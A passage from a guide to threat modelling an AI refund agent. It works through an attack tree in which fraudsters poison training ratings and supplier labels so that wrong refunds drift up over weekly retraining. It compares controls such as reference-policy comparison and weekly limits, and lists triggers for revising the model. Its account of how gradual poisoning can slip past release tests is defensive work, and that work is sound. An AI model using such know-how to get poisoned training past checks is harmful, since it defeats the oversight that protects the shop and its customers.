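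At half a percentage point per update, wrong refunds would rise from 2% to about 6% on average before the shop stopped the attack.

A more complete calculation is harder because the same customer accounts serve all 20 updates, so the full tree combines ordered steps with shared leaves. Budde and Stoelinga left an efficient general method for such trees as an open problem. The shop could instead simulate the attack week by week, which would also let the chance of passing change as the drift grows.

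### Adding controls one at a time

Most of the controls below reduce one leaf's residual likelihood to low. The leaf's overall likelihood then becomes moderate, and it cannot fall further because the fraudsters' capability fit is high. The weekly limit leaves H unchanged, because the first refunds still go through, but it reduces the impact from moderate to low.

| Control | What it changes | Score with this control alone | Score with all controls so far |
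|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| Cap ratings from linked accounts | A | 6 | 6 |
| Have staff recheck a sample of the supplier's labels | B | 6 | 4 |
| Take half the training examples from a fixed, checked set | E | 4 | 4 |
| Compare each version with the reference policy | F | 4 | 4 |
| Keep a signed record of which ratings trained each version | G | 4 | 4 |
| Send refunds for kept items to a person after the 60th each week | Impact at the root | 3 | 2 |

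Capping customers' ratings alone does not lower the score because the fraudsters can still go through the labelling supplier. Pulivarti and colleagues give the general rule that a defence is worth less at a step attackers can complete in several ways. The score falls to 4 when the shop also rechecks the supplier's labels, and it stays at 4 when the shop adds three more controls.

The training record alone scores as well as the comparison with the reference policy, even though a record stops nothing until someone uses it. A team that relied on the score would choose the cheapest control on any required step and see no reason to add another.

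The probabilities distinguish these controls much more clearly. Under the two-standard-error limit, comparing each version with the reference policy instead of the last version cuts the chance of five passes in a row from roughly 60% to below 5%. Retrying would not help the attacker, because a version that wrongly granted 12% of refunds would fail practically every time. If the cap let through 5 of every 17 fraudulent ratings, the same drift would take about 68 updates instead of 20. That would give the shop over a year to notice, but each step would be smaller and so more likely to pass a comparison with the last version.

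The shop should start with the comparison and the weekly limit, because both work whichever way the fraudsters influence the training data. The caps and the checks on labels come next. They slow the drift, but each covers only one route.

Schneider recommends at least two independent controls for every high-priority node. At F, having staff review a random sample of live refunds would be a better second control than a cumulative sum test that used the same 1,000 cases as the release test. That test would not be independent, because both tests would miss any kind of dispute missing from those cases.

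Schneider also advises recording the node that justifies any control which an outside standard does not require. Otherwise someone who later edits the controls to match the standard may remove the control. The comparison with the reference policy could easily be removed this way, because someone who had not seen the tree might mistake it for a duplicate of the ordinary release test.

### Whether the labels and the tree are worth the effort

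Shostack reviewed the NIST draft on the Shostack + Friends Blog, in *Threat Modeling the Genomic Data Sequencing Workflow (Threat Model Thursday)*. He calls the draft one of the most comprehensive published threat models, but doubts that assigning a STRIDE category to every threat is worth the effort. He is also unconvinced by the attack trees, and suggests testing the claim that they help people with less security knowledge understand the risks.

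Schneider cites some evidence on that last point, a 2024 study by Broccia and colleagues which found that users understood attack-defence trees and considered them useful. But considering the trees useful doesn't mean that users find more threats or choose better controls with them.

The attack tree seems worth drawing for the refund agent. It shows that capping customers' ratings leaves the supplier's route open, which the team could easily miss in a list of threats. Drawing it also prompts the team to ask what happens after a failed test, and the answer changes the chance of a successful attack from 97% to 12%.

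The labels matter less, because none of the calculations use them, and the team could drop them without losing much once the tree is complete. They help while the analyst is still looking for leaves. Someone thinking only about poisoned data would probably find A to F, but might not think of the missing record at G without the question about repudiation.

### When to revise the model

Pulivarti and colleagues recommend updating a threat model after any significant modification to the system, and after a device or control fails. The voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which the UK government published in 2025, also covers this. The UK government tells developers and operators to review their threat models regularly and to include attacks such as data poisoning. For the refund agent, four kinds of change should trigger a revision at once:

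| Change | Example | What the shop must redo |
|---|---|---|
| New source of training data | The shop buys conversations from another retailer | Add the source to the diagram and a branch beside A, B and C, then recheck the filter |
| New tool | The agent can now issue store credit | Add a way to profit beside H, and check whether the tool's results enter the training data |
| New permission | The agent may refund orders up to a year old | Rate H and the impact again |
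| New base model | The supplier replaces the model | Repeat the release tests, and rate E and F again |

The shop should keep the same reference rate and expected answers when it changes the base model, because the company rules have not changed. It should approve the new model only if the model's answers match the expected ones.

New controls also change the system. When a team adds a firewall, Pulivarti and colleagues advise drawing it on the diagram and looking for threats against it. The fixed set of checked examples likewise needs its own data store in the diagram and its own leaf beside C in the attack tree.

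The shop should record its reasons for accepting a risk, so that it can tell when they no longer apply. Suppose it leaves C without further controls because only two employees can write to the training set. If it later gives the labelling supplier write access, that reason no longer holds, and the low rating for C may no longer be right.

Weekly retraining should not trigger a full revision, because the team would not finish one before the next was due. But an agent can drift without any of the four changes in the table, so an alarm from the comparison with the reference policy should also trigger a revision. The team would then examine the leaves that the attacker must have completed, starting with any the team had rated low.
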